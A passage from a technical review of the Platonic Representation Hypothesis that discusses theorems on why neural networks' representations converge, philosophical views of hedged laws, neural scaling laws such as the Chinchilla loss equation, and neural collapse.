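The theorem still holds, because its formal statement also allows pairs of different but related states, which can create a gap. But it does not cover models trained only on exact repeats of a scene, the case that motivated it.

Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, disputes the extension to the training method that Balestriero and LeCun used in their experiments. This method pushes the vectors towards a bell-shaped distribution instead of whitening them, and Balestriero and LeCun assume without proof that the solution is still unique up to rotation. Xu constructs a world of two scenes with two observations each. A model that gives both observations of a scene the same value has only two output values, which fit a bell curve poorly. Four values fit better, and the improvement outweighs the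 penalty for separating observations of the same scene. Every optimal solution therefore gives different values to the two observations of at least one scene, and swapping those values produces another optimal solution that isn't a rotation of the first.

Balestriero and LeCun concede that no experiment meets their theorem's conditions exactly. Their experiments test a looser idea suggested by the theorem, that the choice of training pairs strongly affects similarity. On photographs with several human captions each, a text model trained on pairs of different captions had a neighbour overlap of 0.062 with a separately trained image model. The overlap was 0.047 when the same design was trained on pairs of damaged copies of one caption, and 0.042 when it was trained to predict the next token.

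A larger text model, with 109 million parameters, scored 0.184 against DINOv2 on the 1,024 pairs from the original PRH study. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with over 600 times as many parameters, scored 0.154. An important weakness of this comparison is that an image captioner wrote most of the 109-million-parameter model's training texts, so information from images reached that model indirectly. The comparison on human captions avoids this problem. If that comparison had come out the other way, the theorem would still be true, but there would be less reason to think it describes what matters in real networks.

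### How training noise can select a shared solution

A third theorem locates the cause of convergence in the training algorithm. It first appeared in Ziyin, Xu and Chuang's *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), and Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain the proof in detail. They study an embedded deep linear network,

$$f(x) = M_{\text{out}}\, W_D \cdots W_2 W_1\, M_{\text{in}}\, x .$$

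Training adjusts the matrices $W_1$ to $W_D$. The fixed, invertible matrices $M_{\text{in}}$ and $M_{\text{out}}$ represent the rest of a larger network. Two such networks can differ in depth, width and fixed matrices. Each receives its own invertible transformation of the same underlying input, as a photograph and a caption are different views of one scene. The labels are a linear function of the underlying input plus random noise.

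Most solutions with the lowest possible error have representations that don't match. Multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix $T$ and the next by its inverse leaves the output unchanged but alters the representation between them. For the same reason, two linear autoencoders can both reconstruct their inputs perfectly but have different distances between their representations of those inputs.

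Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, removes this freedom. It estimates the direction of improvement from a few examples at a time and takes steps of finite size. Earlier work showed that this is approximately the same as minimising

$$\text{average error} + \eta \times \text{average squared gradient of single examples},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Even at the lowest average error, single examples still pull on the weights because their labels are noisy. SGD therefore favours the solutions where these pulls are weakest.

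A two-layer network with diagonal matrices shows why this leads to a shared representation. Suppose that coordinate $i$ of the underlying input has standard deviation $s_i$, and that the label is $v_i$ times this coordinate plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Let $r_i$ be the factor by which the network's view and its first layer together stretch the coordinate. The second layer must then multiply it by $v_i/r_i$, and the penalty is proportional to

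$$a\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i^2 v_i^2}{r_i^2} + b\sum_i s_i^2 r_i^2 ,$$

where $a$ is the average squared length of the network's input and $b$ that of the label noise. The minimum is at

$$r_i^2 = \sqrt{\frac{a}{b}}\;\frac{\sigma_i |v_i|}{s_i}.$$

The network's view affects only $a$, which is the same for every coordinate, so two networks with different views end up with the same hidden representation, apart from its overall scale. Ziyin and Chuang prove more generally that, for any depth and any sufficient width, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other, up to rotation and scale.

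The proof concerns the minimum of the approximate objective and doesn't show that SGD always reaches it. In experiments, Ziyin and colleagues trained pairs of six-layer networks on differently transformed images of handwritten digits, and all pairs of layers became almost perfectly similar. This happened even with a nonlinear function, tanh, between layers. Two large vision transformers showed clear similarity across many layers, but the match was far from perfect.

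Other evidence suggests that the mechanism has limited influence in ordinary networks. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA reliably picks out corresponding layers, which it couldn't do if every layer matched every other. Simon and colleagues also say the penalty on gradients appears weaker than another side effect of training, a penalty on how sharply the error curves around a solution.

### Six ways to break the match

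Ziyin and Chuang list six departures from their assumptions that destroy the perfect match. Each suggests an experiment:

| Departure | Why the match fails | Possible experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | It balances the sizes of the layers' weights, which makes the representation depend on the view | Give two networks different views and increase weight decay; similarity should fall |
| Infinitely small steps | A difference between neighbouring layers' weights keeps its starting value | Start two networks differently and reduce the step size; similarity should fall |
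| Transformed labels | The favoured solution depends on the labels and their noise | Keep the inputs the same and stretch one network's labels; similarity should fall |
| Stopping short of the lowest error | A network stuck on a plateau has learned only part of the task | Compare networks on a plateau with fully trained ones |
| Features found in only one data set | The labels may depend on something that only one network receives | Add such features gradually; similarity should fall |
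| The edge of stability | The shared solution can curve so sharply that finite steps overshoot it | Make the input coordinates very unequal in scale and vary the step size |

The prediction about labels is the most distinctive, and Ziyin and Chuang note that nobody has yet confirmed it. In the two-layer formula, doubling one coordinate of the labels doubles both $v_i$ and $\sigma_i$, so the hidden layer should stretch that coordinate twice as much as before, relative to the others.

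The two-layer case shows that the prediction about weight decay is compatible with the linear autoencoder result, in which weight decay made separate runs agree. If a view multiplies coordinate $i$ by $z_i$, weight decay leads to $r_i^2 = |v_i| z_i$. Networks with the same view then agree, as the autoencoders did, but a network whose view magnifies one coordinate fourfold stretches it twice as much as a network with an unmagnified view. Weight decay should therefore increase similarity between runs on the same inputs and decrease it between modalities. An experiment that varied both factors could falsify either prediction.

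### Telling the proposed causes apart

None of the PRH's three proposed causes is at work in this theorem. Each network has a single task, so a growing number of tasks can't explain the match. Extra capacity isn't needed once the network is wide enough for the task. Ziyin and Chuang also rule out simplicity, because all the competing solutions compute the same function from input to output. This last contrast is less clear, because Huh and colleagues include the implicit biases of training under simplicity bias, and a bias toward small gradients could be one of them.

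Separate interventions could isolate the causes:

- To test the number of tasks, train networks of one size on the same inputs with one, ten or a hundred sets of labels.
- To test capacity, widen the networks while keeping the tasks, data and training noise fixed. The linear theorem implies no further gain once the width is sufficient.
- To test explicit simplicity, vary weight decay. If simplicity drives convergence between modalities, more weight decay should help, whereas the linear theorem implies that it should hurt.
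- To test noise, change the batch size or step size and compare networks only after they reach the same error.

Noisier training also favours less sharply curved solutions, which complicates the last test. A cleaner version would insert $T$ and its inverse between two layers of a trained network, at a point where this leaves the task, capacity and computed function unchanged. If the representation then drifts back towards its earlier form under continued SGD, but not under training with very small, noise-free steps, the noise caused the drift.

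These interventions wouldn't rule out causes that all the networks share. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that the common structure might come from the algorithms that produce embeddings, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth.

### Identifiability and natural latents

Identifiability theory concerns how far a model's predictions determine its representation. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, review a theorem that covers many classifiers and language models. If two models assign exactly the same probabilities to every output for every input, and their vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's final representation into the other's. Such a map can stretch some directions more than others, so distances and nearest neighbours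 may still differ between the two models. The guarantee also fails when predictions are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose predictions become arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence while their representations remain just as different. They found a similar effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, some of which performed about equally well with quite dissimilar representations. Closeness under a different measure does guarantee similar representations, and in their synthetic experiments wider networks' predictions were closer by that measure. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that identifiability results recover a class of equivalent descriptions that preserve certain relations, so even an exact result doesn't single out one true description of the world.

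*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when one agent's hidden variables must determine another's. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. Each agent's latent must account for everything that connects the two parts, so that the parts are independent once its value is known. Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whatever latent he uses, exactly when hers can also be worked out from either part alone. This second condition is necessary because Bob could use one of the parts as his latent. A latent that meets both conditions is called "natural". For two separate regions of a gas in equilibrium, temperature is natural, because either region reveals it and nothing else connects their details. The theorem also holds approximately when the conditions do,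 but natural latents don't always exist. Whether photographs and captions have one, and whether trained networks use it, are empirical questions. Even a shared latent wouldn't guarantee a high similarity score, since two agents can hold the same information in vectors with quite different distances between them.

### Laws that are partly definitions

In the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn held that some statements in physics function partly as laws and partly as definitions of the symbols in them. He called them symbolic generalizations. His examples include $f = ma$ and Ohm's law, which relates the current through a conductor to the voltage and the resistance. Accepting Ohm's law meant changing what "current" and "resistance" meant.

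One measurement can't test Ohm's law if resistance is defined as voltage divided by current. If 10 volts drive 2 amperes through a wire, its resistance is 5 ohms. The law's factual claim is that the resistance stays the same when the voltage changes, at a constant temperature. At 20 volts the current should be 4 amperes, and a reading of 3 would show that the wire doesn't obey the law. In the same way, $f = ma$ has factual consequences once there is another way to find the force, such as how far a spring has stretched.

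The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (PRH) could become true by definition. Huh and colleagues offer, as a starting point, a refined version in which models converge when the inputs are "sufficiently high information" and the models are "sufficiently high capacity", but neither phrase has a threshold. Suppose that two models share only two of every ten nearest neighbours. A defender could conclude that they lack capacity, and say the same of every other pair that disagrees. If failure to converge is treated as proof of insufficient capacity, no result could count against the hypothesis.

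A convergence threshold can be tested by setting it with some models and applying it to others. Researchers might find that vision and language models start to share at least 30% of their nearest neighbours once the language model's error on a certain text falls below some value. They could then predict the same for language models from other developers, whose models were not used to set the threshold. The prediction would be false if those models' error fell below that value but they shared less than 30% of their neighbours with the vision models.

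"Sufficiently informative" needs a separate measure too. One could ask people to match each caption to its photograph among a thousand others. If they almost always succeeded and the representations of two capable models still differed, missing information would be a poor explanation for the difference.

The choice of what counts as "similar" can make the claim true by definition in a less obvious way. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that nobody can assess the Platonic Representation Hypothesis until its proponents specify which transformations leave a representation the same. If they allow any invertible linear map, Kornblith and colleagues' proof applies, and no score can distinguish models whose vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. The claim that all models converge would then be true only because of the number of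 coordinates. If they allow only rotations and rescaling, the claim can be false.

### Hedged laws

Laws outside fundamental physics often include the hedge "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*. For example, a rise in price reduces demand, other things being equal, but demand may still grow if buyers expect a shortage. Philosophers have long seen a dilemma in such laws. The price law is false without the hedge, but with it the law may mean only that a rise in price reduces demand except in cases where it doesn't, which is trivially true.

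In *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos* (1993), Marc Lange gave the example of a heated metal bar, which expands in proportion to the rise in temperature unless, for instance, someone is hammering on one end. Nobody could list all such exceptions in advance, yet engineers use the law without difficulty.

In *When Other Things Aren't Equal* (1995), Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed that a hedge is acceptable if each exception has an explanation that also accounts for something else. The hammering passes because it makes a noise and leaves dents as well as shortening the bar. "Something interfered" fails because the exception is the only sign of the interference. Someone must be able to check the explanation without looking at the result it excuses.

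The PRH's hedges can pass this test in specific experiments. Huh and colleagues measured competence by how well models performed visual tasks and predicted text, neither of which depends on similarity. If poor captions explain a low similarity score, better captions should raise it for the same two models, as longer captions did in their smaller experiment.

An independent measure of skill can also rule out the excuse that a dissimilar model is not capable enough. The ResNet predictor in Li, Ma and colleagues' study of world models, for example, was dissimilar despite its skill in the maze. A defender could still say that a maze-solving model is too specialised, because the PRH covers only systems that do well at many tasks. Testing that excuse requires a separate measure of generality, such as a fixed list of tasks that a model must pass to count as general-purpose.

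### What such a principle can do for research

A principle that is partly a definition can still guide research by determining what needs explaining. Newton's first law, that a body keeps moving in a straight line unless a force acts on it, would be empty if the only evidence of a force were a curved path. The law is useful because it leads physicists to look for forces they can identify in other ways.

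Ziyin and colleagues propose a similar reversal for neural networks. They suggest treating a perfect match between representations as normal and asking what prevents it, whereas researchers usually treat unrelated representations as normal and ask why some are similar. Their six departures would then play the role of forces, and an experimenter can vary most of them directly. Under this principle, researchers who find that two networks' representations differ would check for weight decay, unfinished training, different labels and features that only one network received.

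When models fail to converge, researchers can reasonably blame insufficient capacity or missing information, provided that they look for the deficiency and count the cases in which they don't find it. Astronomers used the same kind of explanation when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. They kept Newton's laws and blamed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had placed it. They also explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, but they never found it, and in 1915 Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for the anomaly without an extra planet. Both explanations were reasonable when astronomers proposed them, because a telescope could show whether the planet was there.

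## Comparison with neural scaling laws

Neural scaling laws and convergence claims both concern what happens as models grow, and researchers sometimes use them for the same purpose. *Position* (2025) cites both scaling laws and the PRH as reasons to expect findings about small models to carry over to large ones. Scaling laws deserve more confidence because they give numerical predictions for models that nobody has trained yet, while the PRH predicts only the direction of change.

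### The loss equation

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in a language model and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $L$ is the test loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next in a text it hasn't seen. A model that gave each of these tokens a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

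The first term, $E$, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many different words could follow "She opened the". The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. The exponents determine how quickly these two terms shrink.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. With these constants, doubling the parameters reduces the second term by 21%, and doubling the data reduces the third by 18%. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the equation gives

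$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94 .$$

A model with this loss is, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

These are the dimensions of Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their analysis. Gopher, an earlier model from the same company, had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, and took about as much computation to train. The equation predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, which is higher than its prediction for Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size. Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on most of the benchmarks tested.

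### The Kaplan–Hoffmann disagreement and the re-fit

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had made scaling laws famous two years earlier with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and computation, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Their combined equation was

$$L = \left( \frac{D_c}{D} + \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{u/v} \right)^{v} ,$$

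where $N_c$, $D_c$, $u$ and $v$ are fitted constants. This equation has no counterpart to $E$, so the loss falls to zero as $N$ and $D$ grow, which is impossible for unpredictable text. It was still useful over the range they measured. A scaling law can therefore be accurate for every model anyone has trained and wrong about the limit.

For ten times as much computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced the disagreement in two-layer transformers. They attribute it to the fact that only one team counted the embedding parameters in $N$. These parameters are the table of vectors that a model assigns to its vocabulary, and they make up a large share of a small model.

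Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, then found a problem in the fit itself. They reconstructed the data from Hoffmann and colleagues' plots, and the published constants fitted them badly. The published error ranges were also implausibly narrow, as they would have required more than 600,000 training runs when Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. The re-fit gave $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. The predictions compare as follows:

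| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Unlimited parameters and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published constants | 1.99 | 1.94 | 1.69 |
| Re-fitted constants | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.82 |

$B$ is five times larger in the re-fit, but the predictions for real models differ by at most 0.04, and both versions predict that Chinchilla is the better model. The two versions differ most in the limit they predict, as did the two invented similarity curves that fit the same early scores. Scaling laws are better than convergence claims at forecasting results for the next few model sizes, but hardly better at establishing limits.

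### Units, variables and forecasts

The loss equation resembles a law of physics in several ways. It has only two variables, both counts that anyone can check. Its five constants have to fit hundreds of training runs, so many possible results would contradict it. Barkeshli and colleagues tested the power-law form against an exponential curve. When they varied the data, the best power laws had average squared errors 50 to 100 times smaller than the exponential's.

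Loss also has a natural unit. Reducing it by 0.1 multiplies the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 1.1, whether the loss started at 5 or 2. Models divide text into tokens differently, which affects the loss per token, but researchers can correct for this by converting to loss per character or per byte.

Forecasts matter most when comparing scaling laws with convergence claims. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training started, without using any partial results, and it was accurate. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) studied models that reason by generating images frame by frame. It fitted power laws to the error of models with 7.6 to 130 million parameters, then tested them on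 a model with 458 million. The larger model's error was 2% below the prediction on text tasks and 8% above it on tracing curves. This is a test on an unseen case, but the model was only 3.5 times the size of the largest one used in the fit.

### Where scaling laws fail

The constants in neural scaling laws aren't universal. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fitted one equation to three families of language models and got different coefficients for each, though the uncertainties were large. This alone doesn't stop the equation from being a law. Hooke's law, that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, has a constant that varies from spring to spring. The law gives the form of the relationship, and someone has to measure a particular spring's constant before predicting how far it will stretch.

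In other cases, the form itself fails. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, review double descent, in which test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak when the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly, and then falls again. They reproduce it even with polynomials fitted to noisy points. A sum of a constant and falling power laws cannot have such a peak. *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025) trained networks to estimate three numerical quantities. Test loss followed a power law in the amount of data, but as the networks grew, the loss for one quantity fell irregularly and followed no power law.

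Repeated data cause another bend. The Hoffmann equation treats repeated tokens the same as new ones. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that when a pool of text was repeated within the training data, loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. A model with 34 million parameters did worst when about 50,000 tokens appeared some 1,400 times, and one with 344 million did worst when about 4.5 million tokens appeared some 155 times. The peak seems to follow a power law in model size, but the paper doesn't claim that this gives exact predictions for very large models.

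Loss is also easier to predict than the abilities people care about. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on specific tasks and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. In the GPT-4 report, for example, accuracy on a task called Hindsight Neglect had fallen as earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

These failures limit the scope of the loss equation but don't make it unfalsifiable. They are possible only because the equation makes numerical predictions. Its scope could reasonably be limited to one family of models, trained in one way on fresh text of one kind, and well past any double-descent peak. The PRH is meant to apply far more widely, but it has no equation whose predictions could fail in this way.

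### Deriving the exponents

A fitted curve and an explained law can give the same forecast for the next model. But if a developer switches to a new body of text, they must train several models on it and refit the curve before they can use it to forecast. With an explanation, they should be able to derive the new exponent from properties of the text and identify conditions under which the curve will bend. Simon and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no framework could yet robustly predict exponents in advance across realistic settings, but noted recent progress.

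They cite Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, who predict how loss falls with data when model size and computation are not the bottleneck. The argument has three steps:

1. The further apart two tokens are, the less one reveals about the other. Cagnetta and colleagues find that the correlation between tokens $n$ places apart shrinks roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. In a sample of $P$ tokens, random noise in the correlations shrinks as $P^{-1/2}$. A model can therefore learn to use only those tokens whose correlations stand out from the noise, which reach back a distance of about $n^* = P^{1/(2\beta)}$.
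2. The next token becomes more predictable as the model uses more of the preceding text. The uncertainty that more context could still remove shrinks as $n^{-\gamma}$.
3. Putting $n^*$ into the second rule gives the loss above its minimum:

$$L(P) - L_\infty \propto \left(P^{1/(2\beta)}\right)^{-\gamma} = P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)} .$$

This $\beta$ is a property of the text and is unrelated to the exponent in the Hoffmann equation. For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, measured $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$ give a predicted exponent of $0.325/1.76 \approx 0.185$. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the prediction is 0.141. Ten times more data should therefore reduce the excess loss by about 35% on the stories and 28% on the articles.

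To check this, Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch, and the measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the estimated errors. The theory also implies that the loss curves for different context lengths are the same curve, stretched by amounts that depend only on $\gamma$ and $\beta$. In a more demanding test, they rescaled the curves by these amounts, without adjusting $\gamma$ or $\beta$ to improve the match, and the curves nearly coincided.

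The claim to have no free parameters needs some qualification. Estimating $\gamma$ by counting how often each context occurs would take far too much text, so the paper infers it from the losses of trained models. But several architectures gave the same value, including one that works by counting and has no neural network, so $\gamma$ seems to be a property of the text. For the Wikipedia articles, correlations decayed in two stages, and the paper uses the stage that covers the relevant distances. The Wikipedia prediction also has an uncertainty of 0.025, which makes it easier to confirm. The models in these experiments learned to use at most a few tens of tokens of context, whereas commercial models handle hundreds of thousands.

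The theory also implies that it should fail once $n^*$ approaches the longest context a model can read, and for shallow networks and other learners that are slow to exploit the correlations available to them.

Liu and Gore propose a rival explanation, in which the exponents are the same for almost any text. They argue that the part of the loss due to unfinished training is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, because of how a model turns its outputs into sharply peaked probabilities. Two other parts are inversely proportional to the network's width and depth, respectively. In networks of the best shape, width and depth grow together, so each is proportional to the cube root of the number of parameters, and loss falls as $N^{-1/3}$. If each training step uses new text, loss also falls as $D^{-1/3}$. The data exponents of 0.28 from Hoffmann and colleagues and 0.37 from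 the re-fit lie on either side of 1/3.

On this view, the text affects the coefficients but not the exponents. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right, with the language-dependent exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 applying early in training and 1/3 applying later. Researchers could test this by training models on texts with different values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for long enough to see whether their exponents become the same.

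Existing evidence on simpler data does not fit either theory well. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points, in which neither the links nor the walks follow a power law. Loss still fell as a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data, so a scaling law does not require a power law in the data. Neither exponent is close to 1/3, but Liu and Gore's mechanism requires peaked probabilities, and a walker here has about 13 equally likely next steps, so the result may fall outside their theory. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained on progressively simpler artificial versions of English, the exponent for parameters changed steadily while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

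Some derivations of scaling laws add no predictions. *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws* (Bi and Calhoun, 2025) derives the exponent $2s/(2s + 1/\beta)$ for kernel regression, a simpler method. $\beta$ describes how quickly the variation in the data falls off from one direction to the next, and $s$ describes how smooth the target function is. The paper assumes that the $i$-th largest variance shrinks as $i^{-1/\beta}$, but the formula requires $i^{-\beta}$. Even with that correction, the result can't predict anything about a particular task until someone measures $s$ separately from the learning curve the formula is supposed to explain.

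### Equations fitted to similarity

A few studies have fitted equations of this kind to similarity. The curve that Zhu and colleagues fitted to video and text has the same form as the Hoffmann equation, turned upside down because a higher score is better. It fitted best by a wide margin among the several forms they tried. They describe its predictive power as remarkable, but their evidence is how closely the curve matches the scores they fitted it to. One could easily make a real forecast by fitting the curve using up to five captions per video and predicting the score for ten. With 80 frames, their constants for VideoMAEv2 imply a rise from 0.388 with five captions to 0.398 with ten.

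Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, offer the closest parallel to a scaling law. They trained over 600 image classifiers and compared them with the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. For each brain region, they measured similarity with a fitted linear formula, as the brain-scan studies did, and tested the formula on images they had left out. They also compared the mistakes that models and primates made when naming objects. They divided each score by the highest value the measurements allow. If $C$ is the computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations, the fitted curves are

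$$S_{\text{behavior}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}, \qquad S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}.$$

With $10^{20}$ operations, these give scores of 0.47 for behavior and 0.44 for neural responses. With a thousand times as many, they give 0.65 and 0.47. Models' mistakes should therefore keep becoming more like those of primates, but their representations have almost stopped becoming more like the brain's. Only the neural score compares representations, so the study is evidence against any claim that scale alone will make image models and brains fully alike.

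Gokce and Schrimpf also compared the curves with results that were not used to fit them. Curves based on two sets of training images closely predicted the scores of models trained on a third set of about 11 million images. Models given extra training to resist deliberately misleading images moved along the existing curve. The neural scores of 94 models trained by other groups, including CLIP and DINOv2, levelled off in much the same way. Models trained on photographs of places scored below the curve, and training on handwritten digits had almost no effect, so the equation seems to apply to broad collections of objects.

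These checks apply the equation to new data and methods more than to much larger models, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that it may not hold beyond the scales they tested. The behavioral curve, for example, reaches 0.9 at about $10^{32}$ operations, some 200 million times more than Chinchilla used. But its exponent, rounded to 0.06, could be anything from 0.055 to 0.065, and that range alone changes the estimated number of operations by a factor of more than a thousand. The neural ceiling also depends on what they scaled. It was 0.44 when they increased only the model's size and 0.46 or 0.48 when they increased the data.

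Other equations are less developed. The review by López-Cardona and colleagues includes a finding that brain similarity rises logarithmically with language-model size. This trend can't continue forever, because a logarithm has no upper bound and a correlation can't exceed 1. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) tracked the error in a network's representations during training. The error fell smoothly for about 30 million steps, but the paper describes the curve as only roughly a power law, possibly with different exponents at different stages.

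The most extensive equation for resemblance between models concerns single neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared pairs of models of similar size from different families, with up to about 30 billion parameters for language and 5 billion for vision. They counted "Rosetta neurons", pairs of neurons in two models that are each other's closest match by correlation. If $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models, the count follows

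$$|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{a}, \qquad a \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7 .$$

The curves account for about 99% of the variation. Untrained networks had few such pairs and showed no trend, so the matching procedure alone doesn't produce the law. Dravid and colleagues also counted neurons shared by three families and found the same pattern.

With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many Rosetta neurons, but they make up only a fifth as large a share. Whether this counts as convergence depends on whether we measure the number of shared neurons or the chance that a neuron picked at random has a counterpart in another model. There were already hints of the falling share in Gurnee and colleagues' GPT-2 models. Someone who claimed only that "neurons converge with scale" could count either result as support.

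Dravid and colleagues also explain why the exponent is below 1. In their model, features compete for neurons. The most useful features get a neuron almost to themselves, which makes them easy to match across networks, and the rest share neurons in mixtures that differ from one network to the next. As networks grow, the number of features that share neurons grows faster than the number that don't. This implies that Rosetta neurons should respond to increasingly specific things while other neurons don't, which they tested separately from the count and confirmed. Predicting the count for a larger pair of networks before measuring it would be a harder test of the equation.

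### Neural collapse

One regularity about representations is much more exact than any of these curves. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020 and named it neural collapse. Take a network that sorts inputs into $C$ classes, and keep training it after it classifies every training example correctly. In the last hidden layer, as Simon and colleagues summarise the finding, the representations of each class gather tightly around their average, and the $C$ averages form a regular simplex. This is the shape in which all points are equally far apart, such as an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four. Measured from the centre, the angle $\theta$ between any two class averages satisfies

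$$\cos\theta = -\frac{1}{C-1} ,$$

which gives 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.

Later theory explains the simplex as the arrangement that minimises the sum of cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, and a small weight-decay penalty. The theory assumes that the network is flexible enough to place its final representations anywhere and that the classes are of equal size. Under these conditions, neural collapse is a precise claim about when two networks must agree. Two classifiers that have fully collapsed on the same training images have the same kernel up to scale, whatever their width or architecture, so their CKA is 1. Experimenters can test the theory by checking how close a network is to the minimum loss and then measuring the angles. If a ten-class network were very near the minimum and some of its angles were 80°, the theory would be wrong about that network.

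The regularity gives little support to the PRH, however, because the shared structure comes from the labels and the loss. In a collapsed classifier, the class average for cats is as far from the average for dogs as it is from the average for lorries. The averages contain no information about which classes resemble one another, so the networks have converged exactly on something that isn't a model of the world. The pattern of agreement is also the reverse of the usual one in the PRH experiments, where neighbours match better than distances do. Distances between collapsed classes match perfectly, but all the images of cats are at almost the same point, so tiny leftover differences decide which of them are nearest neighbours. Two collapsed networks could therefore have a CKA near 1 and a low neighbour overlap.

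The conditions also exclude most of the models in the PRH experiments. A regular simplex with $C$ corners needs $C-1$ dimensions. A language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens would need vectors with 49,999 coordinates, but most language models use vectors with a few thousand. Tokens differ enormously in frequency, and the same context can have many correct continuations.

### Comparing the claims point by point

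The table sets the PRH's size trend beside the loss equation and the two best-specified regularities about representations.

| | Test loss | Similarity between models (PRH) | Similarity to the visual cortex (Gokce and Schrimpf) | Neural collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Log probability per token, for one model | A score for a pair of models | Accuracy in predicting neural responses, for one model | Spread within classes and angles between them, for one network |
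| Zero point | Perfect prediction | Chance level, which depends on the score and the inputs | No correlation | No spread within a class |
| Equation | A constant plus two power laws | None | A ceiling minus a power law | $\cos\theta = -1/(C-1)$ |
| Scope | One family of models and one kind of fresh text | General-purpose networks, not defined further | Image classifiers trained on broad sets of objects | Classifiers near the minimum of a specified loss |
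| Forecast | Loss of larger models | A rise of unspecified size | Scores for new training data and methods | Exact angles |
| Explanation | Rival derivations of the exponents | Several proposed causes, without rates | None for the exponents | The shape minimises the loss |

The lack of an agreed unit makes it hard to state a scaling law for similarity. CKA is the cosine of an angle, so scores of 0.8 and 0.9 could also be reported as angles of 37° and 26°, and a power law in the score would not generally be a power law in the angle. Loss can be rewritten too, but one reason to prefer the logarithm is that the log probabilities of successive tokens add up to the log probability of the whole text. Neighbour overlap is easy to interpret as a share of neighbours, but its value depends on the number of neighbours and inputs used. An equation for similarity would therefore apply to only one measure,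 unless someone found a way to convert between measures.

The second obstacle is that similarity belongs to pairs. Twenty models have 20 losses but 190 similarity scores, and an equation has to specify what happens when only one member of a pair grows. Gokce and Schrimpf avoided the problem by comparing every model with the same brain recordings, and Dravid and colleagues by matching the sizes of the two models. For pairs of different sizes, the simplest equation would copy the form of the loss equation:

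$$s(f,g) = S_\infty - \frac{a}{N_f^{\,p}} - \frac{b}{N_g^{\,q}} ,$$

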